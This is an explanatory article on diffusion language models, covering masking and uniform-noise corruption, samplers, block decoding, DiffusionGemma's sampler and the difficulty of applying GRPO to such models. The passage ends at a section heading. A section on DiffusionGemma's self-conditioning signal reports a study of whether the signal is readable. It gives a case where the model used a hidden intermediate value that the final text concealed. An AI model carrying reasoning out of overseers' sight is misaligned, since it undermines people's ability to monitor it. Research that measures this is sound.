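# Diffusion language models and reinforcement learning: how denoising differs from token-by-token decoding

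## Two ways to generate text, and how reinforcement learning trains a generator

A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to text and writes by sampling from them. It works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Most current language models are autoregressive, which means they produce one token at a time, from left to right, with each choice depending on the tokens before it. A diffusion language model starts from a sequence of masks or random tokens and refines many positions at once over a series of steps, much as an image generator turns static into a picture. Several companies now offer diffusion language models. *How To Build A Modern Diffusion Language Model* (Kuleshov, Arriola and colleagues, 2026) lists Mercury 2 from Inception, Gemma Diffusion from Google and Nemotron Diffusion from NVIDIA.

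Reinforcement learning comes late in a language model's training. The language model writes answers, a program or another model scores them, and the training algorithm updates the language model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The usual algorithms were developed alongside autoregressive models. They rely on quantities that an autoregressive model provides with almost no extra computation, which is not true of a diffusion language model.

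### Autoregressive models

The chain rule of probability turns the probability of a whole text x, with tokens x₁ to x_L, into a product:

p(x) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) · … · p(x_L | x₁, …, x_L₋₁)

The vertical bar means "given". The formula is exact, because the chain rule holds for any distribution over sequences. An autoregressive model is a network that computes each factor. It takes the tokens so far and returns a probability for every possible next token. If the three tokens of a short text get probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.4, the text has probability 0.04. In practice people add the logarithms of the probabilities instead of multiplying, because a product of a thousand small numbers can be too small for a computer to store.

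Generating text with such a model is slow, because the network cannot predict the third token until the second one exists. A text of 1,000 tokens takes 1,000 sequential runs of the network. Scoring an existing text takes only one run because of the model's causal mask. Modern language models are Transformers, in which each position gathers information from other positions, and the causal mask in an autoregressive Transformer blocks every position from using anything to its right. When the network is run on a finished text, its output at position 5 depends only on tokens 1 to 5, so it is the same distribution the model would have used to choose token 6 while generating. One forward pass therefore returns all the conditional distributions at once, and the probability of the text is the product of the probabilities they give to the tokens that actually came next.

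Training uses the same shortcut. The network receives the true earlier tokens rather than its own guesses (called teacher forcing), so it can learn from every position of a document in parallel. In *Continuous diffusion language models*, Dieleman (2026) credits this combination with making the autoregressive approach so scalable. The shortcut matters just as much for reinforcement learning, which has to score many finished texts.

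### Masked diffusion

A diffusion model has a forward process that corrupts data and a network that learns to reverse the corruption. For images, the forward process adds random noise to the pixels. Tokens have no natural equivalent of a slightly altered pixel, so the forward process for text most commonly hides some of the tokens.

*Large Language Diffusion Models* (Nie, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes the version behind LLaDA, one of the models that much later research builds on. The forward process is not learned. It takes a clean text x₀, draws a number t at random between 0 and 1, and replaces each token independently with a mask symbol with probability t. At t = 0.3, about 30 of every 100 tokens are masked, and at t = 1 they all are. The network takes the masked text xₜ and returns, for each masked position, a probability for every token in the vocabulary. It has no causal mask,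 so a prediction in the middle of a sentence can use the unmasked tokens on both sides.

The training loss is

loss = − average of { (1/t) · sum over masked positions i of log p(x₀,ᵢ | xₜ) }

where the average runs over training texts, values of t and random choices of what to mask. The logarithm inside is ordinary cross-entropy: the penalty is small when the network gave the hidden token a high probability, and large when it gave a low one. Unmasked positions contribute nothing.

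Ye, Xie and colleagues (2025) explain in *Dream 7B* that the factor 1/t gives greater importance to nearly clean texts, while Kuleshov and colleagues describe it as correcting for the fraction of tokens masked. Both descriptions are right, because the factor gives each masked token more weight when fewer tokens are masked, but keeps the total weight the same at every noise level. In a text of 100 tokens, about 10 are masked at t = 0.1, and the error on each is multiplied by 10. At t = 0.9, about 90 are masked, and the error on each is multiplied by about 1.1. The weights add up to about 100 in both cases.

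BERT, Google's 2018 model for analysing text, was trained on the same fill-in-the-blank exercise, but at a fixed masking rate. Varying the rate from 0 to 1 trains the network on every stage between fully masked and complete text. With the 1/t weight, it also makes the loss a bound on the log-probability of the text (the evidence lower bound, or ELBO). This is why a masked diffusion model, unlike BERT, counts as a proper generator of text.

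The model generates text by starting with only masks and reversing the masking process. To go from noise level t to a lower level s, the network predicts all the missing tokens, and on average a fraction s/t of them are masked again. With 100 masked positions, a step from t = 1 to s = 0.75 fills in about 25 and leaves about 75 masked. A separate rule, the sampler, determines which positions stay masked. To teach the model to answer questions, Nie and colleagues repeated the training on pairs of prompts and answers, masking only the answers.

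A masked diffusion model draws the tokens it fills in during a single step independently of each other, given the current partly masked text. *Simple and Effective Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Sahoo, Gokaslan and colleagues, 2024) states this as an explicit modelling assumption. An autoregressive model makes no such assumption, because it chooses each token based on the ones before it.

### Random tokens instead of masks

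Masking is only one way to corrupt a text. In uniform-noise diffusion, the forward process replaces tokens with random ones from the vocabulary. "The cat sat on the mat" might become "The cat violin on the seventeen", where masking would have left two gaps. At full noise the text is a random sequence of tokens, and generation starts from there.

This makes the network's task harder than in masked diffusion. *Scaling Behavior of Discrete Diffusion Language Models* (von Rütte, Fluri and colleagues, 2025) gives an argument for why. If the noise tokens in the noisy text were marked, the network could ignore them and fill in the gaps, which is exactly masked diffusion. Without the marks, it must also work out which tokens are wrong. Masked diffusion is in turn harder than autoregressive prediction, because the gaps can fall anywhere, not only at the end of the text.

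In exchange, uniform noise lets a model revise tokens it has already generated. In plain masked diffusion, each token changes only once, from masked to filled, so a wrong word is as permanent as in an autoregressive model unless the sampler has an extra rule for masking filled tokens again. A uniform-noise model is trained on text with plausible-looking wrong tokens, and it can replace any token at any step.

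Whether masking or uniform noise works better depends on scale and on what is being measured. According to Kuleshov and colleagues, masked models usually train faster and reach better perplexity (a measure of how well a model predicts real text, where lower is better), while uniform-noise models are usually stronger when the sampler has few steps or must steer the text towards some property. In scaling experiments by von Rütte and colleagues, however, every type of noise converged to a similar loss when computing power was the limit, and uniform noise favoured larger models trained on less data. They confirmed the trend with a uniform-noise model of 10 billion parameters. These results weaken the case for masking as the better choice in general, but they concern training loss and provide little evidence about how well the models solve problems. *Less Uniform Discrete Diffusion is More Powerful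 and Scalable* (2026) adds that existing samplers for uniform-noise models are not designed for complex reasoning.

Google's Gemma Diffusion uses uniform noise, but most open-source diffusion language models use masks. Outside researchers can train these open-source models further, so the literature on reinforcement learning is mostly about masked diffusion.

### A short history

Researchers had tried diffusion on simple discrete variables before 2021, when Austin, Johnson and colleagues introduced a general framework, D3PM, in *Structured Denoising Diffusion Models in Discrete State-Spaces*. In D3PM, a table gives the probability that each token turns into any other. Masking and uniform noise are two choices of table, and masking did best in their tests on character-level text. They also showed that an autoregressive model is a special case of D3PM. If the forward process masks tokens one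 at a time from right to left, with no randomness, then reversing it generates text from left to right, and the loss becomes ordinary next-token prediction.

These early models trailed autoregressive ones by a wide margin. Lou, Meng and Ermon (2023) narrowed the gap with SEDD, introduced in *Discrete Diffusion Modeling by Estimating the Ratios of the Data Distribution*. SEDD learns probability ratios, which measure how much more or less probable a noisy text would become if one of its tokens were different. It beat OpenAI's GPT-2, by then four years old, at comparable size. In 2024, Sahoo and colleagues introduced MDLM, a much simpler model. They showed that when the noise consists of masked tokens, the training objective reduces to a weighted average of fill-in-the-blank losses. With careful engineering, their models came within 15 to 25% of autoregressive perplexity.

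Researchers scaled up diffusion language models in 2025. Nie and colleagues trained LLaDA, with 8 billion parameters, from scratch on 2.3 trillion tokens. Dream 7B needed less training because Ye and colleagues started from the weights of Qwen2.5 7B, an autoregressive model from Alibaba, and converted it to a diffusion model by training it on 580 billion more tokens. Later, *LLaDA2.0* (Bie, Cao and colleagues, 2025) extended the LLaDA line to 100 billion parameters, and *Improved Large Language Diffusion Models* (2026) described a new 8-billion-parameter model, trained from scratch, that outperforms both the original LLaDA and Dream on average. Research on continuous diffusion for text, which adds noise to the numerical vectors that represent tokens, almost stopped after 2023 and, as Dieleman recounts, revived in 2026.

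### Learning from verifiable rewards

In the training described so far, the network learns to imitate texts that people wrote or selected. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards needs only a way to check an answer. The model receives a prompt, such as a mathematics problem, and samples a complete answer, known as a rollout. A program compares the final result with the known solution, or runs the generated code against tests, and returns a reward, typically 1 for correct and 0 for wrong. *The Flexibility Trap* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the dominant way to improve reasoning, but stresses that training can reinforce a correct solution only if the model sometimes finds one.

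The reward is just a number, and nobody can differentiate through the checking program to learn how the answer should change. The policy gradient gets around this. ("Policy" is the field's word for the model that makes the choices.) Write the expected reward as a sum over all possible answers o, each with its probability p(o) and reward r(o). Training can only change the probabilities. A small change in p(o) equals p(o) times the change in log p(o), which gives

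gradient of expected reward = average over rollouts of { r(o) · gradient of log p(o) }

We can estimate the average on the right by sampling answers. For each sampled answer, the update moves the weights in the direction that would make that answer more probable, in proportion to its reward. For an autoregressive model, log p(o) is a sum of token log-probabilities, so the update is a sum with one term per token.

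Updates based on raw rewards are noisy. To reduce the noise, reinforcement learning methods subtract a baseline, an estimate of the expected reward, from each reward. The result is called the advantage. Answers that score better than expected become more likely, and those that score worse become less likely.

Another complication comes from reusing data. Rollouts are expensive, so developers often make several updates from one batch. After the first update the model is no longer the one that wrote the batch. The importance ratio corrects for the difference:

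ρ = probability of the token under the current model / probability under the model that sampled it

If a token had probability 0.20 when the model wrote it and has 0.25 now, ρ is 1.25, and the algorithm multiplies the token's advantage by that number. When ρ strays far from 1, the old batch is a poor guide to the current model and a few tokens can dominate the update. Proximal Policy Optimization, or PPO, a widely used algorithm, handles this by clipping. For each token with advantage A it maximises the smaller of two quantities:

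ρ · A and clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A

Here clip keeps ρ within a narrow range, for instance 0.8 to 1.2 when ε = 0.2. If a good token's ratio has already risen above 1.2, the clipped quantity is the smaller one, and because it is constant, it stops pushing the token's probability up. Likewise, once a bad token's ratio has fallen below 0.8, the clipped quantity stops pushing its probability down. But if a bad token has become more likely, say with ρ = 1.5, the unclipped quantity is smaller, so the algorithm can still correct the mistake by pushing the token's probability down.

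### GRPO, with numbers

PPO gets its baseline from a second network, the value network, which predicts the reward from a partly written answer. That network is usually about as large as the language model. It is also hard to train, because in language tasks the score normally arrives only at the last token. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, to do without it. GRPO samples a group of answers to the same prompt and uses the group as its own baseline:

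A = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose the model writes 8 answers to a problem and 2 are correct, so the rewards are two 1s and six 0s, with a mean of 0.25. The squared distance from the mean is 0.5625 for each correct answer and 0.0625 for each wrong one. These average 0.1875 over the eight answers, and the square root of that is the standard deviation, 0.433. Each correct answer gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong answer gets −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58. (*Reinforcement Learning-driven Diffusion Models* (Ma, Wei and colleagues, 2026) divides by the group size of 8 when computing the standard deviation; software that divides by 7 gives +1.62 and −0.54.) The eight advantages sum to zero. Each rare success counts for more than each common failure, and if all eight answers were right, or all wrong, the model would learn nothing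 from the prompt.

Every token in an answer then receives that answer's advantage. In a correct solution of 200 tokens, the decisive algebraic step and the comma after it both get +1.73. This credit assignment is crude, and it works only because, over many rollouts, useless tokens appear in right and wrong answers alike, while useful tokens appear more often in right ones. Large groups help, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that GRPO often runs with far more samples per prompt than PPO because an answer's advantage depends entirely on the other answers in its group. The DeepSeekMath team sampled 64 answers per question.

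That team also made only one update per batch, so the current model and the sampling model were identical. When they are identical, ρ always equals 1, clipping has no effect, and GRPO reduces to the plain policy gradient with group-relative advantages. The full objective also includes the KL term, a penalty for drifting away from a frozen reference copy of the model. Some later work omits this term, including *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026), which trains models to use tools in mathematics.

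Versions of GRPO also differ in whether they use a ratio for each token, as *DeepSeekMath* does, or a single ratio for the entire answer, as in the formula in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). For an autoregressive model this is a design choice, because one forward pass under each of the two models being compared is enough to compute all the token ratios, and their product is the ratio for the answer. For a diffusion language model, the two versions lead to different problems.

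### What GRPO takes from an autoregressive model

GRPO needs the exact probability of every token in every rollout, because its importance ratio divides one probability by another and its update follows the gradient of a log-probability. The causal mask guarantees that scoring the text later recovers the same conditional probabilities that the model used to generate it.

GRPO also needs a fixed order of decisions. Token 5 is always chosen after tokens 1 to 4 and before token 6, so "the choice of token 5" refers to one choice in one context. A variant of GRPO in *DeepSeekMath* relies on this order even more. A second model scores each step of the reasoning, and a token's advantage is the sum of the normalised scores for the steps that end at or after that token, because a token can affect only what follows it.

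When a diffusion language model writes a page of working that ends in "the answer is 12", it may have filled in "12" first, as a guess on a blank page, or last, with all the working in view. The network would assign the token a very different probability in each case, and the finished page does not show which case occurred. The model may also have filled in several other tokens in the same denoising step, with no order among them. Ni and colleagues note that, in general, such a model has no unique probability for a token given its position, and that the probability of the whole text is a sum over every route by which the model could have reached it. Even if the model fills one position at a time, a text of 10 tokens has 3,628,800 possible orders.

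## How a diffusion language model decodes, step by step

At each denoising step, a diffusion language model's network makes predictions, and a sampler uses them to produce the next version of the sequence. The sampler determines the order in which tokens appear, how many appear at once and whether any of them can change later. Developers can change the sampler without retraining the network.

### One sentence, decoded two ways

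Suppose a prompt asks how far a car goes in 3 hours at 20 km per hour, and the answer is "It travels 60 km in 3 hours.", which is eight tokens, counting the full stop. The table shows a masked diffusion model filling in two positions per step, always keeping its most confident predictions. Each □ is a mask, and the probabilities are invented for illustration. The last column shows how far an autoregressive model would have got after the same number of network runs.

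| Step | Network's top guess for each mask | Sampler keeps | Diffusion text after the step | Left-to-right text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | □ □ □ □ □ □ □ □ | (nothing yet) |
| 1 | It 0.60, travels 0.35, 20 0.30, km 0.70, in 0.55, 3 0.65, hours 0.80, full stop 0.95 | hours, full stop | □ □ □ □ □ □ hours . | It |
| 2 | It 0.70, travels 0.45, 20 0.40, km 0.90, in 0.75, 3 0.92 | km, 3 | □ □ □ km □ 3 hours . | It travels |
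| 3 | It 0.90, travels 0.60, 60 0.65, in 0.97 | It, in | It □ □ km in 3 hours . | It travels 60 |
| 4 | travels 0.85, 60 0.95 | travels, 60 | It travels 60 km in 3 hours . | It travels 60 km |

At step 1, the network reads the prompt followed by eight masks. It returns a full probability distribution for each mask, though the table lists only the top token. The sampler ranks the eight top tokens by probability, writes in "hours" and the full stop, and leaves the other six positions masked. The two written tokens are now final. In LLaDA, Nie and colleagues ensure this by giving every filled position a confidence of 1, so that it never again ranks among the least confident. At step 2, the network reads the prompt, six masks and the two written tokens, and the cycle repeats. The network doesn't need a step counter because the masks already show how much of the text is missing.

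At steps 1 and 2, the model's top guess for the third position is "20", copied from the question. Both times the sampler discards the guess because other positions score higher, and nothing of it reaches the next step. At step 3 the position is still masked, but more of the sentence around it is filled in, and the model predicts "60". The model can change its prediction for a position at every step until the sampler fills that position.

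The autoregressive model needs eight runs to finish. It picks "60" on the third, when its input contains only the prompt and "It travels". The diffusion model needs four runs and picks "60" with "km in 3 hours" already in place to its right. But it fills in "travels" in the same step as "60", so neither word can depend on the other, which can cause errors when the words have to agree.

### Which positions to fill first

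In principle the sampler should pick positions at random, because training hid tokens at random. Ben-Hamu, Gat and colleagues (2025) point out in *Accelerated Sampling from Masked Diffusion Models via Entropy Bounded Unmasking* that with a perfect network and one token per step, the order would make no difference, since the chain rule gives the same probability in any order. Real networks predict some positions much better than others, so order matters. In the example, a random sampler could have filled the third position at step 1, and "20" would have stayed in the answer.

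A sampler avoids many such mistakes by first filling the positions where the network is most confident. In the version Nie and colleagues call low-confidence remasking, the network fills in every masked position, and the sampler then masks the least confident guesses again. This raised the accuracy of LLaDA's base model from 52.3% to 64.7% on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths word problems.

For the version of LLaDA trained to answer questions, the same change cut accuracy from 72.0% to 12.9%. Nie and colleagues had padded short training answers with end-of-text tokens and trained the network to predict those too. The network therefore predicted end tokens with very high confidence, so the sampler filled them in first and the answers contained far too many. Making the model generate the answer in blocks of 32 tokens, from left to right, raised accuracy to 73.8%. Because accuracy can depend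 this much on the sampler, a benchmark score for a diffusion language model means little unless the sampler is reported too.

Besides confidence, which is the probability of the top token, a decoder can rank positions by the margin between the top two tokens or by the entropy of the whole distribution, which is zero when one token has all the probability and grows as the probability spreads out. These rules can disagree. For example, one position might have three tokens with probabilities 0.50, 0.45 and 0.05, while another has one token at 0.50 and ten others at 0.05 each. Confidence is 0.50 in both, but the margin rule fills the second position first because its margin is larger (0.45 against 0.05), and the entropy rule fills the first because its entropy is lower (0.86 against 1.84). In tests on LLaDA, Ben-Hamu and colleagues found that all three rules beat random order.

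### How many positions to fill at once

The simplest samplers fill a fixed number of positions per step. This uses more steps than necessary when the network predicts many tokens with high confidence, and it risks errors when every prediction has low confidence. *Diffusion LLM with Native Variable Generation Lengths* describes an adaptive alternative that uses a confidence threshold of 0.9 to decide which tokens to fill in parallel.

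The entropy-bounded sampler of Ben-Hamu and colleagues looks at the group of tokens as a whole. It ranks the masked positions and fills as many as it can while

(sum of their entropies) − (largest of those entropies) ≤ γ

where γ is a budget that the user sets. Suppose the entropies in rank order are 0.01, 0.02, 0.05, 0.30 and 0.90, and γ is 0.1. The first four positions pass, because without the largest they add up to 0.08. Adding the fifth would bring the total to 0.38, so it stays masked.

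The formula limits how much the tokens filled in one step can depend on each other. A token that the network is nearly certain about can hardly vary with its neighbours, so drawing it separately does little harm. The formula leaves out the largest entropy because one uncertain token is harmless if all the others drawn with it are close to certain. With γ = 0 the sampler fills one token per step, and with an infinite γ it fills them all at once. Ben-Hamu and colleagues found that the rule made LLaDA and Dream about two to three times faster on coding and maths benchmarks without loss of accuracy. The guarantee is approximate because it relies on the network's own entropies, which can be low even when its predictions are wrong.

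The random, confidence-based and entropy-bounded samplers all make a token final when they fill it. They differ only in how good the evidence for that token is by then.

### Samplers that erase their own work

Another family of methods lets filled positions become masks again. *Remasking Discrete Diffusion Models with Inference-Time Scaling* (Wang, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) introduced ReMDM, which gives every filled token a small probability of returning to a mask at each step. The sampler fills extra positions to make up for those it erases. Suppose 50 of 100 positions are masked and the next step should leave 40 masks. An ordinary sampler fills 10. With a remasking probability of 0.1, ReMDM erases about 5 of the 50 filled tokens and fills about 15 masks, which again leaves 40. ReMDM works on existing models without retraining because the proportion of masks at each noise level is the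 same as in training.

In one variant, the model first writes most of the text in the normal way. The sampler then keeps the number of masks constant for a while, erasing some tokens and filling others, before it completes the text. Another variant is more likely to erase tokens that the model had low confidence in when they were filled. Wang and colleagues found that, with enough steps, unprompted text was close in quality to text from an autoregressive model with the same architecture.

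*Random Remasking Scales Masked Diffusion Inference* (Zhou, Wu and Zanette, 2026) describes every denoising step as two operations. The network completes the whole draft, then the sampler erases part of it. Ordinary decoding can erase only positions that were already masked before the step. The paper's sampler, Random Remask-Denoise, picks the positions to erase at random from the entire draft. It repeats the step with the same fraction erased until the completed draft stops changing or it reaches a limit on repeats, then moves to a smaller fraction. Erasing more of the draft removes more mistakes but leaves the network less to work from, so it makes sense to start with a large fraction and reduce it over time.

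Without any retraining, this raised accuracy on hard Sudoku puzzles from 19.7% to 93.5%. On 3-SAT, a logic problem in which every condition involves three true-or-false variables, accuracy rose from 86% to 98.5%. Zhou and colleagues attribute the gains partly to the structure of these tasks. A Sudoku cell follows from the other eight in its row, so a partly erased grid still determines most of the missing numbers. Few sentences are as tightly constrained, so the puzzle results are a poor guide to how much the method would help with ordinary prose. It also beat other correction methods on HumanEval+, a coding benchmark.

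Under these samplers, no token is final until the last step. A plain masked sampler needs at most one network run per token, but a sampler that erases tokens can keep running for as long as the user allows.

### Blocks and the key-value cache

Each run of a diffusion model takes more computation than a run of an autoregressive model, so using fewer runs does not guarantee faster generation. At every layer of a Transformer, the network computes two vectors for each position, a key and a value, which attention uses to update other positions. Under a causal mask, a token's vectors never change as the text grows, so an autoregressive model stores them in a key-value cache and processes only the newest token in each new run. In a model like LLaDA, attention connects every position to every other, so filling one masked position can change the vectors everywhere, and the network has to process the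 whole sequence again at each step.

Some methods reuse old vectors anyway, which introduces a small error. According to *Fixed State, Long Reach* (2026), Fast-dLLM caches text that is no longer changing and refreshes the cache at set points.

A cleaner solution is block-wise generation, which Arriola, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025), in *Block Diffusion*, developed as a middle way between autoregressive and diffusion models. The model writes blocks from left to right and uses diffusion inside each one. *SDAR* (2025) gives the factorisation:

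log p(x) = log p(block 1) + log p(block 2 | block 1) + log p(block 3 | blocks 1 and 2) + …

Block-wise generation applies the autoregressive chain rule to blocks instead of tokens. Finished blocks never change, so the model can cache their keys and values. The length also doesn't have to be chosen in advance, since the model can keep adding blocks until one contains an end token.

LLaDA also decodes in blocks of 32 tokens, but only its sampler imposes them. *Encoder-Decoder Diffusion Language Models for Efficient Training and Inference* (2025) notes that models trained on full sequences still need attention in both directions over the whole sequence when they decode in blocks, so their caches are only approximate. A model trained block by block has learned to predict each block without seeing later ones.

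Block size determines how freely a model can choose the order in which it fills positions. If it fills one position at a time, the eight-token sentence about the car has 40,320 possible orders as a single block. Two blocks of four allow 576 orders, four blocks of two allow 16, and blocks of one allow only ordinary left-to-right decoding. Smaller blocks also limit the available context, because a position can use text to its right only inside its own block. According to Kuleshov and colleagues, block sizes run from dozens of tokens to thousands, and developers often choose the size that makes best use of the GPU, so the freedom of the order depends partly on hardware. *Set Diffusion* (2026) loosens the constraint on order by replacing left-to-right blocks with arbitrary sets of positions.

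### DiffusionGemma's sampler

DiffusionGemma, which Kuleshov and colleagues call Gemma Diffusion, combines most of these ideas. It is a block-wise model with uniform noise, and the DiffusionGemma Team at Google DeepMind (2026), in *DiffusionGemma Technical Report*, published its sampler in full. The model first reads the prompt with causal attention and caches the keys and values. It then fills a canvas of 256 positions with tokens drawn at random from a vocabulary of about 262,000. Each denoising step runs as follows:

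1. The network reads the canvas, the cache and a signal from the previous step, and returns a distribution for all 256 positions, including those that already hold sensible words.
2. The sampler sharpens the distributions by dividing the network's raw scores by a temperature below 1.
3. It draws one candidate token per position, each independently of the others.
4. It ranks the positions from lowest to highest entropy and accepts candidates in that order until the entropies of those already accepted exceed a budget of 0.1.
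5. It puts a fresh random token in every position it did not accept.

The acceptance rule is the entropy-bounded rule with γ = 0.1, which is strict. A position where the network gives one token 98% and another 2% has an entropy of about 0.1, enough to use up the whole budget. Fifty positions with an entropy of 0.002 each would also use it up. The last accepted position never counts against the budget, so every step accepts at least one candidate.

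DiffusionGemma's sampler recomputes the set of accepted tokens at every step, whereas an entropy-bounded sampler for a masked model would keep each token it accepted. A token accepted at step 3 can be rejected at step 4 if the network's prediction at that position has become less certain, and a random token then replaces it. In *Neither Parallel Nor Sequential*, Asaria, Salomone and Gandhi (2026) counted 4,524 such reversals across 600 generations. Only 220 of the generations had none.

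The temperature falls linearly from 0.8 at the first step towards 0.4 at the 48th, the last step allowed. At 0.8, a choice between two tokens at 70% and 30% becomes roughly 74 to 26, and at 0.4 it becomes 89 to 11. The schedule is meant to let the sampler explore early and commit to tokens later. In practice, the sampler rarely reaches the lowest temperatures, because it stops once the average entropy over the canvas is at most 0.005 and the network's top choices are the same as in the previous step. This takes about 12 steps on average, and at step 12 the temperature is still about 0.71.

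When the sampler stops, it outputs the network's top choice at each position and discards the sampled canvas. An average entropy of 0.005 over 256 positions allows a total of 1.28, far above the acceptance budget of 0.1, so the finished text can contain tokens that the sampler never accepted. The model then runs once more over the finished canvas to add it to the cache. Those 256 tokens are then permanent, and the next canvas starts from noise.

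Asaria and colleagues also measured the order in which the sampler first accepts each position, using a rank correlation that is 1 for strict left-to-right order and 0 for no relation to position. The correlation was between 0.43 and 0.60 for maths, code, factual questions and open-ended requests, so on these tasks the model tends towards left-to-right order without following it closely. It was about zero for JSON, a rigid data format full of brackets and labels. Some of the order is undefined, because the average step accepted 13 to 26 new tokens together in maths, code and open-ended answers.

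### The signal between steps

Replacing a rejected position with a random token would normally discard the network's predictions for that position. If the network was split between "eight" and "nine", the next step would receive only the random token. Self-conditioning carries the predictions forward. Each token in the vocabulary has an embedding, a vector that represents it inside the network. After each step, the model computes an average of all these embeddings for each position, weighted by the tokens' predicted probabilities. A split of 70% "nine" and 30% "eight" gives a vector 70% of the way from "eight" to "nine". A small extra network transforms this vector, and the model adds the result to the embedding of whatever token is in that position at the next step.

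The model therefore passes itself information that appears in no token, so people may not be able to follow its reasoning. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall et al., 2026) measured the longest chain of computation between two points that a person can read. If the information is unreadable, that chain runs through all 48 steps and is 28.6 times as long as in Gemma 4, the autoregressive model from which Google built DiffusionGemma. At the usual 12 to 16 steps, it would be about a third of that length. If the information is readable, the chain is only 1.1 times as long as in Gemma 4.

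To find out which figure applies, they removed part of the signal. At each position they kept only the eight most probable tokens, or only tokens with a probability above 0.03, and spread the remaining probability evenly over the rest of the vocabulary. With either method, the model did as well as before on maths, coding and science benchmarks, so it does not seem to need the information in the unlikely tokens. They then examined the tokens they had kept, using 800 real user prompts. Even at the first step, more than 85% of the tokens above the 0.03 cut-off matched or resembled the final token at that position or one within ten places of it. Most of the signal therefore consists of guesses about the text that is about to appear.

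This is good evidence that the signal is readable on average, but Engels and colleagues also found an exception. They asked for a number sequence in which each term depends on earlier ones, with the word "Gold" in place of any final digit 3. In successful runs, the model often wrote the 3 first, used it to calculate later terms, and only then replaced it with "Gold", so the final answer did not show a number the calculation depended on. They also warn that their results may not apply to models trained differently, and that large amounts of reinforcement learning on outcomes, for example, could make the signal harder to read. *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* cites both Engels and colleagues and Asaria and colleagues as support for readability, but the latter studied acceptance order and entropy and did not test the signal itself.

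In the same study, DiffusionGemma was asked how many square numbers lie between 400 and 800, and told to give the answer before the reasoning. At step 4, its top guess was 9. Over the next three steps, it filled in the reasoning and changed the answer to 8, which is correct. An autoregressive model would have had to commit to a number before writing any of the reasoning. Revision is not reliable, however. In other cases, the model settled on an answer and the words around it before the reasoning was complete, then failed to change it, especially when a correction would have shifted all the later tokens by one position.

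### Replaying a generation

To score a finished answer, reinforcement learning needs the context for each choice the model made. An autoregressive model's finished text records all of those contexts.

If a masked diffusion model never erases tokens, the finished text and the step at which each token was filled in are enough to reconstruct every partly masked sequence the network saw. In the example about the car, the model filled in the eight tokens at steps 3, 4, 4, 2, 3, 2, 1 and 1. If the sampler can erase filled tokens, one step number per position is not enough, and the record has to include the sequence at every step.

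DiffusionGemma needs the most recorded data. The record must contain every canvas, including the random tokens, because they were also inputs to the network. It must also contain the self-conditioning signal for each step, unless the developer recomputes it by rerunning all the earlier steps in order.

| | Autoregressive | Masked diffusion without erasing | DiffusionGemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order | Left to right | Any order, chosen by the sampler; left to right between blocks if block-wise | Any order within a canvas of 256 tokens, left to right between canvases |
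| Decisions per step | One token | One or more tokens, drawn independently | A candidate for all 256 positions, of which the sampler accepts some |
| Revision | None | None once a position is filled | Any position until the canvas is finished, none afterwards |
| Visible context | Everything to the left | The prompt and all filled positions on both sides; no later blocks if trained block-wise | Earlier text, the whole current canvas and the signal from the previous step |
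| Record needed for replay | The finished text | The finished text and the step at which each position was filled | Every canvas and every self-conditioning signal |

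## Why good token predictions can still make bad sequences

The training loss of a masked diffusion model adds up a separate penalty for each hidden token, but readers and checking programs judge the whole text, where one wrong digit can ruin a page of correct working. If a model gets each token right 99% of the time and its errors are independent, only about 7.6% of its 256-token texts contain no error (0.99 to the power of 256). Getting nine texts in ten right would take 99.96% accuracy per token. Real errors tend to cluster and many are harmless, so this is only a rough guide, but formal bounds also grow with the length of the text. *Transformer-Based Masked Diffusion Models Provably Learn Distributions with Latent Structure* (2026) multiplies the network's error per token by the text's length to bound the error for the whole text.

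The same arithmetic applies to autoregressive models. Masked diffusion has two further sources of error, both listed in *DSL-LLaDA* (2026). The model fills several positions in one step without coordinating them, and it works from partly finished texts that differ from the ones it saw in training. A perfect network would fix only the second problem.

### Filling two positions at once

Suppose half the texts in a training set read "New York" and half read "Los Angeles", each two tokens long. When both tokens are masked, the best prediction is 50% "New" and 50% "Los" for the first slot, and 50% "York" and 50% "Angeles" for the second. If the sampler fills both slots in one step, it draws each token separately, so all four combinations are equally likely and half the texts read "New Angeles" or "Los York". If it fills one slot first, say with "New", the network gives "York" a probability of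 100%, so the name is always correct.

This problem does not show up in the training loss. Measured in bits (logarithms to base 2), a token predicted at 50% adds 1 bit to the loss. Both tokens are masked with probability t², and together they add 2 bits. When only one is masked, the other determines it, so it adds nothing. With the 1/t weight, the loss at noise level t is (1/t) · t² · 2 = 2t, which averages 1 bit over all values of t. No model can do better, because a choice between two equally likely names has an entropy of 1 bit. This loss corresponds to filling in tokens one at a time. *Masked diffusion as random sequential adsorption* (2026) explains that the loss measures the quality of the predictions, and that generating in a limited number of steps adds a separate error.

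For the tokens filled in one step, that added error is their total correlation:

total correlation = (sum of the tokens' separate entropies) − (entropy of the tokens taken together)

The total correlation for the two cities is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 bit. It is zero only when the tokens are independent, given the text so far. If the network is perfect, total correlation summed over all steps and averaged over texts equals the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the true distribution and the sampler's. KL divergence is the average number of extra bits needed to encode text from the true distribution with a code designed for the sampler's. The entropy-bounded sampler keeps total correlation below its budget, so with the two cities it would fill only one slot per step.

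The same problem occurs with longer groups of tokens. *Generation Order and Parallel Decoding in Masked Diffusion Models* (2026) used blocks of binary digits that had to satisfy a parity rule, such as having an even number of 1s. Drawing each digit independently from its exact probabilities still broke the rule close to half the time.

High confidence does not prevent the problem either. *ParallelBench* (Kang, Galim et al., 2025) gives the example of copying a list while replacing one randomly chosen item with a new one. If the list has 20 items, each position has a 95% chance of keeping its original item. A sampler that accepts every top choice above 90% therefore fills all 20 positions at once with the original items. The answer is always wrong because no item was replaced, even though the predicted probability for each position was correct.

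### How many steps a correct text needs

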